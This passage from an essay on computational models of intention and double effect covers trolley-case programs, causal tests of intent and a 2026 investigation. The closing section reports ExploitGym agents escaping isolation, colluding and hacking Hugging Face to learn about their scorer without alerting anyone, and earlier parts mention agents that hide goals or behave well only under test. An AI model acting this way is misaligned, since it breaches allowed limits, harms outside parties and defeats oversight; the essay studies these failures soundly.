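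In one example, a care robot falsely tells an elderly man that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthy. If the program's user gives the false belief a value of −1, double effect forbids the lie because the belief is a means to the man's health. If the user gives the −1 to the lie itself instead, double effect forbids it because the act is bad.

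In another example, a boat will sink unless the crew throws its heaviest passenger overboard. In the equations, he dies if they throw him overboard or if the boat sinks, and the other three die only if it sinks. HERA's version of double effect permits throwing him overboard. He would have drowned with the others anyway, so HERA does not count the act as a cause of his death and leaves his death out of the calculation.

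The conclusion may be acceptable, but the reasoning is too permissive. McMahan's case, in which a man's enemy is about to murder him, has the same structure. Under this test, someone else who shot the man first to take his organs would not have caused his death, if the model records only whether he dies and not when or how.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, avoided this by tracing the chain of events that actually happened. In their example, Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw another. The bottle would have broken without her throw, but she still broke it. In the boat case, their approach would count the death as an effect of throwing the man out.

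Berreby and colleagues also objected to an earlier program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya. The programmer had to label each killing as intentional or not, so the program repeated a judgement the programmer had already made. Berreby and colleagues wanted their program to derive that judgement from an ethically neutral description of events and a separate set of ethical rules. Their program permitted flipping the switch but rejected the push. It also rejected flipping the switch when there were more people on the side track than on the main one.

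Their program does this without any information about the agent's goal. It equates using a harm as a means with intending it, so it would give the same verdict on an ordinary bystander who turns the trolley and on one who turns it because she hates the person on the other track. Critics such as Walen, who think her malice doesn't make the act impermissible, would welcome that result.

All these programs need a person to specify what causes what. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) criticises HERA because a robot using it cannot revise its causal model when circumstances change. Lindner and colleagues noted the same limitation and began to address another, uncertainty about values. They simulated a robot that initially did not know whether killing three people or baking them a cake was good. After it observed one person praising a cake and another condemning a death, its confidence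 that double effect permits killing fell from 50% to 20%. The robot was learning what people value, but its programmers still supplied the causes and intentions.

### Five rules and two plans

Because most goals take more than one action, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, extended the rules to whole plans. They did so partly because judging each step alone would forbid an early loss that makes a larger benefit possible later. For the trolley problem, they valued the survival of the five people at 5 and their deaths at −5, and the one man's survival at 1 and his death at −1. Pulling the lever therefore totals 5 − 1 = 4, while doing nothing totals 1 − 5 = −4. The footbridge case has the same totals, but Lindner and colleagues also gave the act of pushing a value of −1.

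The table shows their verdicts, with a goal-only rule added for comparison. The stated goal in both cases is that the five survive.

| Rule | What the program checks | Pull the lever | Push the man | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-only rule | The goal includes nothing bad | Permits | Permits | Easy |
| Utilitarian rule | No other plan could reach a higher total | Permits | Permits | PSPACE-complete |
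| Ban on all harm | Leaving out actions would not have avoided any harm that remains at the end | Forbids | Forbids | co-NP-complete |
| Ban on harm as a means | The goal does not depend on any harm that remains at the end | Permits | Forbids | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | No action is bad in itself, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means, and the final total is positive | Permits | Forbids | co-NP-complete |

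The push violates double effect in two ways, because pushing is bad in itself and because the death is a means. The utilitarian rule permits both acts and forbids doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues also tested a rule based on the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, under which a robot must neither cause harm nor allow harm it could prevent. That rule forbids every option in both trolley cases.

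The last column describes how the work grows with the size of the problem in the worst case. "Easy" means the program only has to read the values of the goals. For a co-NP-complete rule, the program can reject a plan with one counterexample, which is quick to verify, but it may have to search an enormous number of possibilities before it can approve a plan. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard and probably harder. The utilitarian rule is PSPACE-complete because it compares the plan with every outcome that any other plan could have reached.

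The search for means grows so fast because several actions can each be enough to cause the same effect. Lindner and colleagues describe a plan that lights a room with both a lamp and a candle so that somebody can see an object. The person can still see the object if the light from either source is removed, so a program that tested the sources one at a time would wrongly classify lighting the room as not a means to seeing the object. The program therefore has to test combinations. Removing every source at once can also give the wrong answer, because pressing a toggle switch twice has the same result as not pressing it at all, but pressing it once has a different result. A plan of 30 actions that each contribute to the same effect has over a billion combinations.

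Real cases may be much easier than the worst case. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) proves a similar hardness result for a causal definition of harm. But it predicts that complexity will rarely be a major obstacle in practice, even for large policy decisions, because many of the variables will behave alike.

The goal-only rule takes the least computation because the programmer has already done the difficult part by specifying the goal. The easy calculation would not help an investigator who first had to find out what the goal was.

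### Describing the same push in more detail

The footbridge model uses a single fact, "dead on track", for both the man's death and his position on the track. When the program removes that fact, the man is back on the bridge, the trolley runs on and the five die, so his death counts as a means.

A programmer could just as reasonably record the man's position and his survival separately. The push puts him on the track, his body stops the trolley, and the collision kills him. If the program now removes only his death, he is still on the track and the trolley still stops. The program therefore classifies his death as a side effect, although the events are the same.

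The programmer must also decide whether pushing is bad in itself. Lindner and colleagues scored it as bad, while Berreby and colleagues treated it as neutral, arguing that pushing somebody off a bridge is wrong but pushing alone is not. These two decisions produce four versions of the same case.

| How the programmer describes the push | Value of pushing | Is the death a means? | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
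| One fact, "dead on track" | Bad | Yes | Forbids, for two reasons |
| One fact, "dead on track" | Neutral | Yes | Forbids, because of the means |
| Separate facts, "on track" and "dead" | Bad | No | Forbids, because of the act |
| Separate facts, "on track" and "dead" | Neutral | No | Permits |

This is the closeness problem in a computer model. The finer model separates the man's death from his being on the track, just as Bennett separated the civilians' deaths from their seeming dead. The programmer can restore the original verdict by giving "on track" a negative value, since being pushed in front of a trolley is bad for a person whether or not he dies. But a programmer who does this because the push should be judged impermissible is doing what Delaney called backsolving.

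Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test still works after this change, because it deletes the man from every statement that mentions him. Their model already recorded his position and death separately. Berreby and colleagues' program is more sensitive to the change. In their model, one event, the crash, both kills the man and stops the train. If a programmer split the crash into a collision that stops the train and an injury that kills him, the harmful event would no longer be the one that saves the five.

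Timing causes a similar problem, because the 2019 definitions count only harm that remains when the plan ends. A robot might lock a guard in a cupboard, fetch medicine the guard was keeping from a patient, and then let the guard out. Nobody is locked up at the end, so the plan passes the ban on harm as a means and even the ban on all harm. Lindner and colleagues knew about this and suggested adding a permanent fact, such as "the guard has been locked up", which would make the plan fail if the programmer thought to include it.

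Adding detail does not always make a model more accurate, and no general rule determines the right level of detail. A sensible precaution is to run each case under several reasonable descriptions and distrust any verdict that changes. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) extended HERA with Kant's ban on treating people merely as means. Users must select which coded reading of "means" to apply, which at least makes one such modeling choice visible.

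### Goals that nobody checks

The programs also accept whatever goal somebody enters. If the programmer enters the one man's death as the malicious bystander's goal, the goal-only rule and double effect both forbid her to pull the lever. If the bystander writes the description herself and falsely enters the survival of the five as her goal, both permit it. The plan is the same in each case, so the program cannot detect the lie.

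Govindarajulu and Bringsjord make the same point with two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. One car has learned to like killing dogs and the other has not. Both hit the dog, but only the second car complies with double effect. A record of what the cars did would not show this difference, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require access to a system's intentions at all times. They say nobody could verify a system whose inner workings are completely hidden. Asking it what it intends would mean relying on its honesty.

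Knowing what the system values would not be enough to tell what it intends. Most people would highly value winning a million dollars, but few intend to win it, because they don't expect to succeed. A classical planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, avoids this difficulty because its user has to enter the goal.

The requirement is much harder to meet when the agent is a person. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposed using the same logic to control guns. In one simulation the program locks an attacker's rifle, and in another it lets the police fire because killing the attacker will save four officers. The prover took less than a second to justify the lock and three seconds to justify leaving the police weapon unlocked. Under the 2017 test, the attacker's death would not be a means, because the officers are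 still safe if he is removed from the description.

The program needs information about what the person holding each gun intends. Bringsjord and colleagues list this requirement but don't explain how a gun or a street camera could detect someone's intentions. A person carrying a rifle into a car park might be an attacker, a hunter or an off-duty police officer, so the proof is only as reliable as the guess about what that person intends.

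### Work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently started using language models to do some of the programmer's work. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) describes a prototype in which an expert gives a language model a planning problem and broad principles such as privacy. The model drafts specific rules, and the expert reviews and ranks them before the planner uses them. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) builds on the psychologist Kurt Gray's theory that people judge wrongs by looking for an agent who intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. It uses language models to label the agents, victims and causes in a written story.

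Using a language model to describe the case would save a lot of typing, but the level of detail would then depend on the model. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), the language model Gemma-4 31B identifies the moral dilemmas in a text and rewrites each as true-or-false statements that a logic solver can check. The model is instructed to make the two competing duties contradict each other where possible, so a contradiction that the solver finds may come from the instructions and not from the story. Similarly, if a model recorded a death as "dead on track" because that was the shortest wording, a result that depended on that wording may come from the shorthand and not from the story.

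Logicians have also studied what it means to intend something. The tactical bomber may be certain that he will destroy the munitions plant if and only if the children next door die. In a logic where intending either result implies intending the other, he intends the deaths if he intends to destroy the plant. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that such logics are too strong, and develops one in which a person need not intend every side effect they foresee. This preserves the distinction between intended and foreseen harm, but someone still has to specify which result the bomber intended.

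*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) likewise takes the agent's purpose as an input. In one example, Karli plans to murder a rival candidate to get a job and keep it securely. The program checks whether she could still achieve that purpose if everyone did the same, and forbids the murder because she could not. To get this answer, the researchers had to add facts about causes and common sense by hand.

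Other projects define side effects without referring to a stated goal. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is about pricing the risks of software agents. It defines a side effect as a change to something listed in a contract, such as a bank ledger, that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing and that the agent cannot easily undo by itself. A payment therefore counts as a side effect even when the agent's task was to make it. This definition suits an insurer, who has to cover the loss whatever the agent was trying to do, but it can't separate means from side effects.

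*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) instead states the doctrine in ordinary words, in a constitution for an AI agent. One article prohibits intending harm "as a means or an end" but potentially allows harm that the agent only foresees. The article contains no test for what counts as a means, so the model has to supply its own, which readers can't inspect as they can HERA's equations.

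Many modern agents have no list of goals for a program to read. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that intention is straightforward to determine in agents built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards, plan only implicitly. Developers know what they rewarded, but as the two cars show, the agent may be trying to do something else.

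## Causal tests of what an agent intends

Even when researchers can't read an agent's goals directly, they can ask what the agent would have done if some result had been certain anyway. Several have based definitions of intention on that question. Someone who takes an umbrella to keep dry would leave it at home if she were certain to stay dry without it. She would still take it if her hall floor were certain to get wet anyway, so the wet floor is only a side effect of taking it.

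### Fixing one result at a time

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) turned this idea into a definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. The definition needs a causal model, which lists the relevant facts and how they depend on one another, and a utility, a number for how good the agent considers each outcome. An agent intends to affect a result if some other act would have at least as high a utility when that result is held fixed at what the chosen act would produce.

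In the switch case, let the bystander's utility be minus the number of deaths. Pulling the lever gives −1 and not pulling gives −5. Now suppose the five are certain to survive, as they would if she pulled. Not pulling then gives 0, which beats −1. She no longer has a reason to pull, so she intends to save the five. Suppose instead that only the one man's death is certain. If she does not pull, all six die, which gives −6. She would still pull, so she does not intend his death.

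In Thomson's loop case, the answer depends on how the model describes the collision. Pulling gives −1 in every row of this table.

| Case | Result held fixed | Utility of not pulling | Does she intend to affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | The five survive | 0 | Yes |
| Switch | The one dies | −6 | No |
| Loop, with collision and death as one fact | The collision kills the one | −1 | Yes |
| Loop, with collision and death as two facts | The trolley hits the one | −1 | Yes |
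| Loop, with collision and death as two facts | The one dies | −6 | No |

If the model treats hitting the man and killing him as a single fact, fixing that fact stops the trolley whether or not the bystander pulls the lever. Splitting the fact in two turns the death into a side effect, as it did with the programs that judged the footbridge case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this and suggest that the single fact suits an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. That makes sense as psychology, but it lets a bystander who thinks of the two separately say that she intended less.

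The definition deals better with Bennett's objection about terror bombing. If the civilians' deaths were certain anyway, the surrender would follow without a raid, so the bomber intends the deaths even if the model lists them separately from the appearance of death. In Johnston's fortress, the explosions cause the deaths and, by a separate route, the signals on the enemy's screens. Making the deaths certain would not produce a surrender, so the definition treats them as a side effect because they lie on a branch off the causal path to the goal.

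### Results that count only together

If the five's survival and the man's death were both certain in the switch case, not pulling would give −1, the same as pulling. Without a further condition, the man's death would therefore count as intended, as part of the pair. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a minimality condition, which counts a group of results as intended only if no smaller part of it would be enough. The five's survival is enough by itself, so the man's death does not count as intended.

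Causal tests of intent need to cover groups of outcomes because people often act for several reasons. For example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, and he gains 50 units from each death. If either death were certain anyway, he would still plant the bomb to cause the other. His reason to plant it disappears only if both deaths are certain, so he intends both. If he gained only from Rufus's death, he would have no reason to plant the bomb once that death was certain, and Sibella's death would be a side effect.

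The condition can also exclude a goal. Studying lowers a student's utility by 1 but gets her good grades worth 10, which lead to a job worth another 10, for a total of 19. If the grades were certain, the job would follow and not studying would give 20, so she intends to get the grades. If only the job were certain, not studying would give 10, so she would still study. Making both certain would remove her reason to study, but making the grades certain is enough, so the definition says that she does not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding her sense of accomplishment to the model as a separate fact. But someone using the definition to find her final goals would have to know to add it.

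Unlike Berreby and colleagues' program, the definition can distinguish an ordinary bystander from one who hates the man on the side track. Suppose the one who hates him gains 1 unit from his death and doesn't care about the five. If he were certain to die anyway, she would have no reason to pull the lever, so under the definition she intends his death. But this answer depends on already knowing what she values.

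### The choice of alternatives

One must also decide which alternatives to consider. In another example, Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund a programme supporting five schools and four clinics, or one supporting two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 unit to him, and either programme costs 1. He chooses the first, which has a net value of 8. If the five schools were certain anyway, he would switch to the second programme, because he would then have five schools and five clinics, for a net value of 9. Guaranteeing the schools is therefore enough to change his choice, so under the definition he does not intend to support the clinics.

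That is plainly wrong, but the error disappears if the only alternative is to do nothing. Doing nothing gives 5 if only the schools are certain and 4 if only the clinics are, both less than 8. If both are certain, doing nothing gives 9, so he intends to support both.

Doing nothing isn't always the right comparison, however. Suppose a man can save two people and ruin his new shoes, or save one person and keep them clean. He values each life saved at 10, ruined shoes at −10.5, and the trouble of any rescue at −1. Saving two is worth 8.5 to him and saving one is worth 9, so he saves one. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, he intends only to save that person. If we compare it with saving two, he also intends to protect his shoes, because he would save two if the shoes were safe.

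Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second answer and suggest that the alternatives may need to include whatever society regards as the moral choice. They seem right about the shoes. But anyone who follows this suggestion has to decide what the man should have done before working out what he intended. Ordinary people did much the same thing in the experiments on blame, and critics usually call it a bias.

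Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately from intention. Blame depends on how much more likely the act made a bad result than an alternative would have, and it is reduced if that alternative would have been a heavy burden on the agent. Suppose six people will die if nobody pulls a lever, and pulling it would lower the sixth person's chance of dying to 20% but would not help the other five. If pulling the lever is no burden, a person who does not pull it has a blame score of 0 for each of the first five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth. The probabilities can be the agent's own or the ones he should have had. For a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug, they recommend using the probabilities he should have had, which amounts to a foreseeability rule.

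### Good luck that nobody caused

The definition so far identifies which facts an agent wants to affect, but not how the agent wants them to turn out. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends the best of the results it thinks possible.

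Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found two faults in this addition. An agent can count as intending a result it has no power over, and it can fail to count as intending the result it acted for. They imagine a recommendation algorithm that earns a reward when the user keeps watching, which it can achieve by showing addictive videos. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the highest reward, though the algorithm cannot make this happen. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm counts as intending the user to keep watching when the user is asleep, but not when the addictive videos are what keeps the user watching.

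Ward and colleagues' revised definition holds a result fixed only in the circumstances where the agent meant to bring it about, and applies the minimality condition to those circumstances as well as to the results. A sleeping user would "watch" whatever the algorithm showed, so the definition excludes occasions when the user is asleep. They prove that, under this definition, an agent intentionally causes a result only if its decision caused the result in the agent's own picture of the world.

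An old philosophical example shows why the agent's own beliefs matter. Another Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and he gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not kill him intentionally, because he believed the pedestrian was a stranger.

The garage fire example comes from the same paper. The revised definition counts Bob's insurance money as intended, but not the loss of Alice's car. It still excludes the student's job because it keeps the minimality condition.

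### Why watching is not enough

All these calculations start from a utility that somebody has written down. An observer has to infer the utility of a stranger or a trained program from its behaviour, and even unlimited observation may not be enough.

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent whose goal is the coin makes the same moves as an agent whose goal is to reach the end. Suppose an observer initially thinks the coin is three times as likely to be the goal. Any recording of the agent's play is equally probable under both explanations, so after a thousand recordings the odds are still three to one. The same problem arises with McMahan's two bomber pilots and with the kind and malicious bystanders at the lever.

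People still infer intentions from behaviour, often sensibly. The cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a model of how they do it, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner summarise. It represents a situation as a diagram of choices, chance events and payoffs. In the model, the agent's intention is the smallest set of results that, if fixed whatever the agent did, would make some other act at least as good. The model combines this intention with the act's total utility to predict whether people will find the act permissible. The researchers tested these predictions against human judgements in many moral dilemmas.

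In related experiments, more people approved of pulling the lever when it would save more lives. When only one person was on the main track, they found it more permissible to pull if that person was the bystander's brother. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that people take account of the greater value a brother's life has to the bystander. Wanting to save a brother is also an innocent explanation for pulling the lever. With one stranger on each track, someone who cares equally about both has no reason to pull, so a person who does pull may want the man on the side track dead. But that inference depends on which other aims the observer considers, and a juror who dislikes the defendant may consider too few.

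### Changing the situation

Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test in which an experimenter guarantees a result and sees whether the agent then acts differently. If it does, that result was one of its reasons for acting. For example, if the children in the hospital were already dead, the terror bomber would have no reason to fly, but the tactical bomber would still take off.

In 2022 Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues showed how an agent trained on CoinRun could learn the wrong goal. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, so that it was sure to get the coin, it still ran to the end of the level. By Ward and colleagues' test, the agent had not been running there to get the coin. Other agents, trained on levels with the coin in varying places, stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of them, so by the same test they did intend to get it.

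Strictly speaking, an investigator should test every combination of results that includes the coin, because the agent might have had several reasons. That would take far too many tests, so the experiment shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

Ward and colleagues prove that their test agrees with the definition based on utility if the agent chooses the best available policy after every possible change and changes course only when it gains by doing so. No real system is that consistent. The test also applies so widely that a thermostat that turns off the heating when the sun warms the room would count as intending a warm room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a broad range of systems, and say that the more a system behaves like a rational agent, the more appropriate it is to describe it as having intent.

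Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the reply was to call for emergency help and not self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the reply was to take the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that the first reply was meant to get the user to seek help.

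In another demonstration, researchers instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead. When the researchers told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then "banana". By the test, GPT-4 intended the means ("monkey") as well as the goal ("banana").

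Another demonstration was ambiguous. GPT-4 carried out a request that gave the user hazardous information, but refused when the user claimed to know the information already. Taken literally, this result means that the model intended the user to learn it. Ward and colleagues give two other explanations. The model may not have known what it was passing on until the user's claim alerted it. Or it may have known from the start, and the claim made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful.

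Moving the coin in CoinRun changes very little besides the coin's position, but telling a language model that a result is already settled also gives it new information about the user and the topic. The aspirin demonstration has this weakness, since news of an ambulance changes what good advice would be. A better experiment would compare many wordings, including some that mention the same facts without guaranteeing the result.

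### The intention quotient

The tests so far give yes-or-no answers. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) proposes a score called the intention quotient. It measures where the agent's policy falls between the lowest and highest chance of a result that any reasonable policy could achieve in a given situation. If the lowest chance is 0.1, the highest is 0.9 and the agent's is 0.7, the intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75.

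The gap between the highest and lowest chance, here 0.8, is the scope of agency. If the chances ran only from 0.60 to 0.62, a policy at 0.615 would also score 0.75, but the score would mean little because the agent could barely change the chance. When Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotient over several moments, they weight each moment by its scope of agency. Suppose an agent scores 0.75 at a moment with a scope of 0.8, and 0 at a moment with a scope of 0.1. Its weighted average is 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67, whereas a simple average would be 0.375.

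They applied the method to a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing. The road is slippery, and a parked truck hides the pedestrian from the driver. Before starting, they decided that a quotient of at least 0.75 would count as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided that the scope was at least 0.5. For the recorded events, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope was only 0.18. By the time the car could have seen the pedestrian, it could do little to avoid the collision, so the recorded events were not enough to determine whether it hit the pedestrian intentionally.

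The method then generates variations on the events, with a drier road, a less cautious pedestrian or no truck. Cano Córdoba and colleagues used these variations to test three drivers that had looked almost identical in the original events. *Towards Responsible AI*, Filip Cano Córdoba's 2025 doctoral thesis, explains how the team had programmed each driver.

| Driver | How the researchers programmed it | Sets of events examined | Final quotient | Conclusion |
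|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | To reach the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance | 21 | 0.86 | Evidence of intention |
| Second | To ignore the pedestrian | 100, the limit | 0.53 | Not enough evidence |
| Third | To drive cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | Evidence against intention |

The scores match how the drivers were programmed, and the reckless driver's score falls in between, as it should. The simulation was simple and used hand-designed drivers, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it would be right about a real car.

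As in the 2018 definition, the result depends on which alternative policies are considered. Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave out policies under which the car stops for no reason. If they had allowed a car that never moves, the lowest chance of a collision would be 0. In the first example, the agent with a 0.7 chance of a collision would then score 0.78 instead of 0.75, and a careful agent with a 0.2 chance would score 0.22 instead of 0.125. Both would seem more intent on a collision, even though they drove the same way as before.

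A more serious weakness is that the quotient does not separate goals or means from side effects. In the switch case, the one man's chance of dying can be anything from 0 to 1, and a bystander who pulls the lever makes it 1. Her quotient for his death is therefore 1, the same as her quotient for saving the five. To separate the two results, an investigator needs a variation in which saving the five and killing the man require different acts, such as one with a second, empty side track. A bystander who wants to save the five would use the empty track, and her quotient for the man's death would fall to 0.

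Averaging would then hide what the variation showed. The scope of agency is 1 in both versions, so her average is 0.5, which falls under "not enough evidence", even though the empty track alone should have been enough to show that she did not want him dead.

*Towards Responsible AI* suggests adjusting the thresholds to the standard of proof, with a stricter one for a criminal conviction than for a civil claim. That is reasonable as long as nobody reads the quotient as a probability. A quotient of 0.95 means that the agent made the result almost as likely as it could, not that there is a 95% chance the agent intended it.

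### What the agent believed

A high quotient can also come from a mistake. *Towards Responsible AI* describes a car whose vision system reads speed limits of 30 as 80. The car drives at 80 km/h in the slowest zones, as it would if it were speeding on purpose, although it is trying to obey the signs. The thesis defends this result because, for other road users, the car is equivalent to one that speeds deliberately. That is a good reason to take the car off the road, but a poor one for treating the manufacturer as if it had built a car to speed. *Towards Responsible AI* itself holds that makers of intentionally harmful systems should face a higher standard than negligent makers.

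An investigator could test for this mistake by changing the signs. If the car obeyed a limit of 50 and sped only where the sign showed 30, a fault in reading the signs would explain this better than an intention to speed. But the investigator would have to suspect the fault before thinking of the test. Cano Córdoba and colleagues' method also requires an accurate model of the street and a full description of the car's policy, which may be hard to extract from a neural network.

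The thesis notes that researchers have trained agents that learn to hide their goals. Such agents could mislead methods that infer goals from behaviour. Changing the situation helps only if the agent treats the changed situation as real, since an agent that recognised an experiment could behave well until it was over.

Investigators can run a program through a hundred variations of a situation, but they can't return Bob to his garage with the insurance money already in his account and see what he does. With people, they have to rely on changes that happened by chance. If a gunman's target unexpectedly left the building and the gunman followed, that is stronger evidence of his aim than anything he did while the target was inside.

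### Requirements for a legal definition

In 2022 Hal Ashton, who studies the legal side of algorithms, published seven requirements for a definition of intent that courts could apply to algorithms. Ward and colleagues summarise these requirements and compare them with their own definition. Most of the examples in this table come from cases discussed earlier.

| Requirement | Example | Does Ward and colleagues' definition meet it? |
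|---|---|---|
| The agent must have foreseen that its act could cause the result | Nobody intends a freak accident | Yes |
| The result may be unlikely | A long shot at a distant enemy | Yes, any chance above zero will do |
| What counts is how the agent saw things | Louis and the pedestrian | Yes |
| Intent does not depend on success | A gunman who misses | Yes, because it depends on the agent's beliefs |
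| Intending a goal includes intending the necessary steps | Making a user say "monkey" to get "banana" | Yes |
| An agent can indirectly intend a side effect | The passengers on a plane that a man bombs for its cargo insurance | No |
| Intending a later result requires commitment to the later acts | A plan that takes several steps | Yes, because the definition covers whole policies |

The sixth requirement is a version of oblique intention, which Ward and colleagues leave out because they want to capture only what the agent desires. A legislator could add it fairly easily by also counting as intended any result the agent thought practically certain, but that would require evidence of what the agent believed, which the behavioural test was designed not to need.

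Some agents trained by reinforcement learning have no model of the world, so it isn't obvious that they have beliefs about what their acts will bring about. They learn by trial and error which act to choose in each situation, and then look up the answer. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that such agents can still have intentions, much as people can act intentionally out of habit. They start from Duff's account, on which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. In their argument, the agent's rewards stand in for wanting, and its training stands in for the belief because it made acts that led to the reward more frequent.

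Ashton and Franklin admit that this may stretch the idea of belief too far. They also consider another of Duff's tests, under which people intend an effect if they would consider their act a failure without it. Many agents keep a running estimate of the reward they can expect, so an investigator might prevent a result and see whether the estimate falls. This looks promising, because the estimate should fall if the result was a goal or a means, and stay about the same if it was a side effect that earned no reward or penalty of its own. However, Ashton and Franklin only sketch the idea and do not test it.

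They conclude that such an agent may have intentions only when considered together with the environment that trained it. If so, a court would need the training data as well as the program. Ashton and Franklin add that the law relies on jurors to judge intent partly because people share an understanding of the world, and a juror cannot assume an algorithm shares it.

Some rules can avoid asking what an agent intends. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes four levels of safeguards for research on deceptive systems, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. The level depends on how much harm the research could do, whatever its stated purpose. That suits a rule about precautions, which has to apply before anyone has done harm. The same approach would not work for fraud, because a false statement is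 fraudulent only if the person who made it meant to deceive.

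## AI agents that did harm while pursuing assigned tasks in 2026

In the summer of 2026, investigators tried to find out why AI agents had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. The agents had been given the harmless task of hacking practice targets, but they attacked outsiders in the hope of completing it. The investigators could read the agents' written reasoning and rerun some of the models from the moment before an attack, which nobody can do with a human suspect, but they were still unsure what some of the agents had believed.

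### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages through a server meant for installing software. About 700 of them then used stolen credentials and malicious datasets to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

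OpenAI let two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

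Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how they would be scored. OpenAI's early account, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that they broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark, ExploitGym. Between 30% and 40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible as written, and many agents had realised that theirs was. They had worked out how to generate the flag without using the flaw, but thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI made no such check, so they could have passed by handing in the flag. The attack did not help them, but it was still their means, because they carried it out to reach their goal.

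To test this explanation, the investigators had AI tools label the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
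| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tools labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect the labels closely and say these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

Even the agents' final goal is less certain than their assignment suggests. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but might help the others. One of them wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that wanted only a high score for itself would have had little reason to volunteer. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they volunteered.

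There is more direct evidence that the agents knew they were overstepping. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified flaw, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering, although the agents had already hacked the computer they would have used to send the email. None alerted a human. The investigators found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of the task, but they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this.

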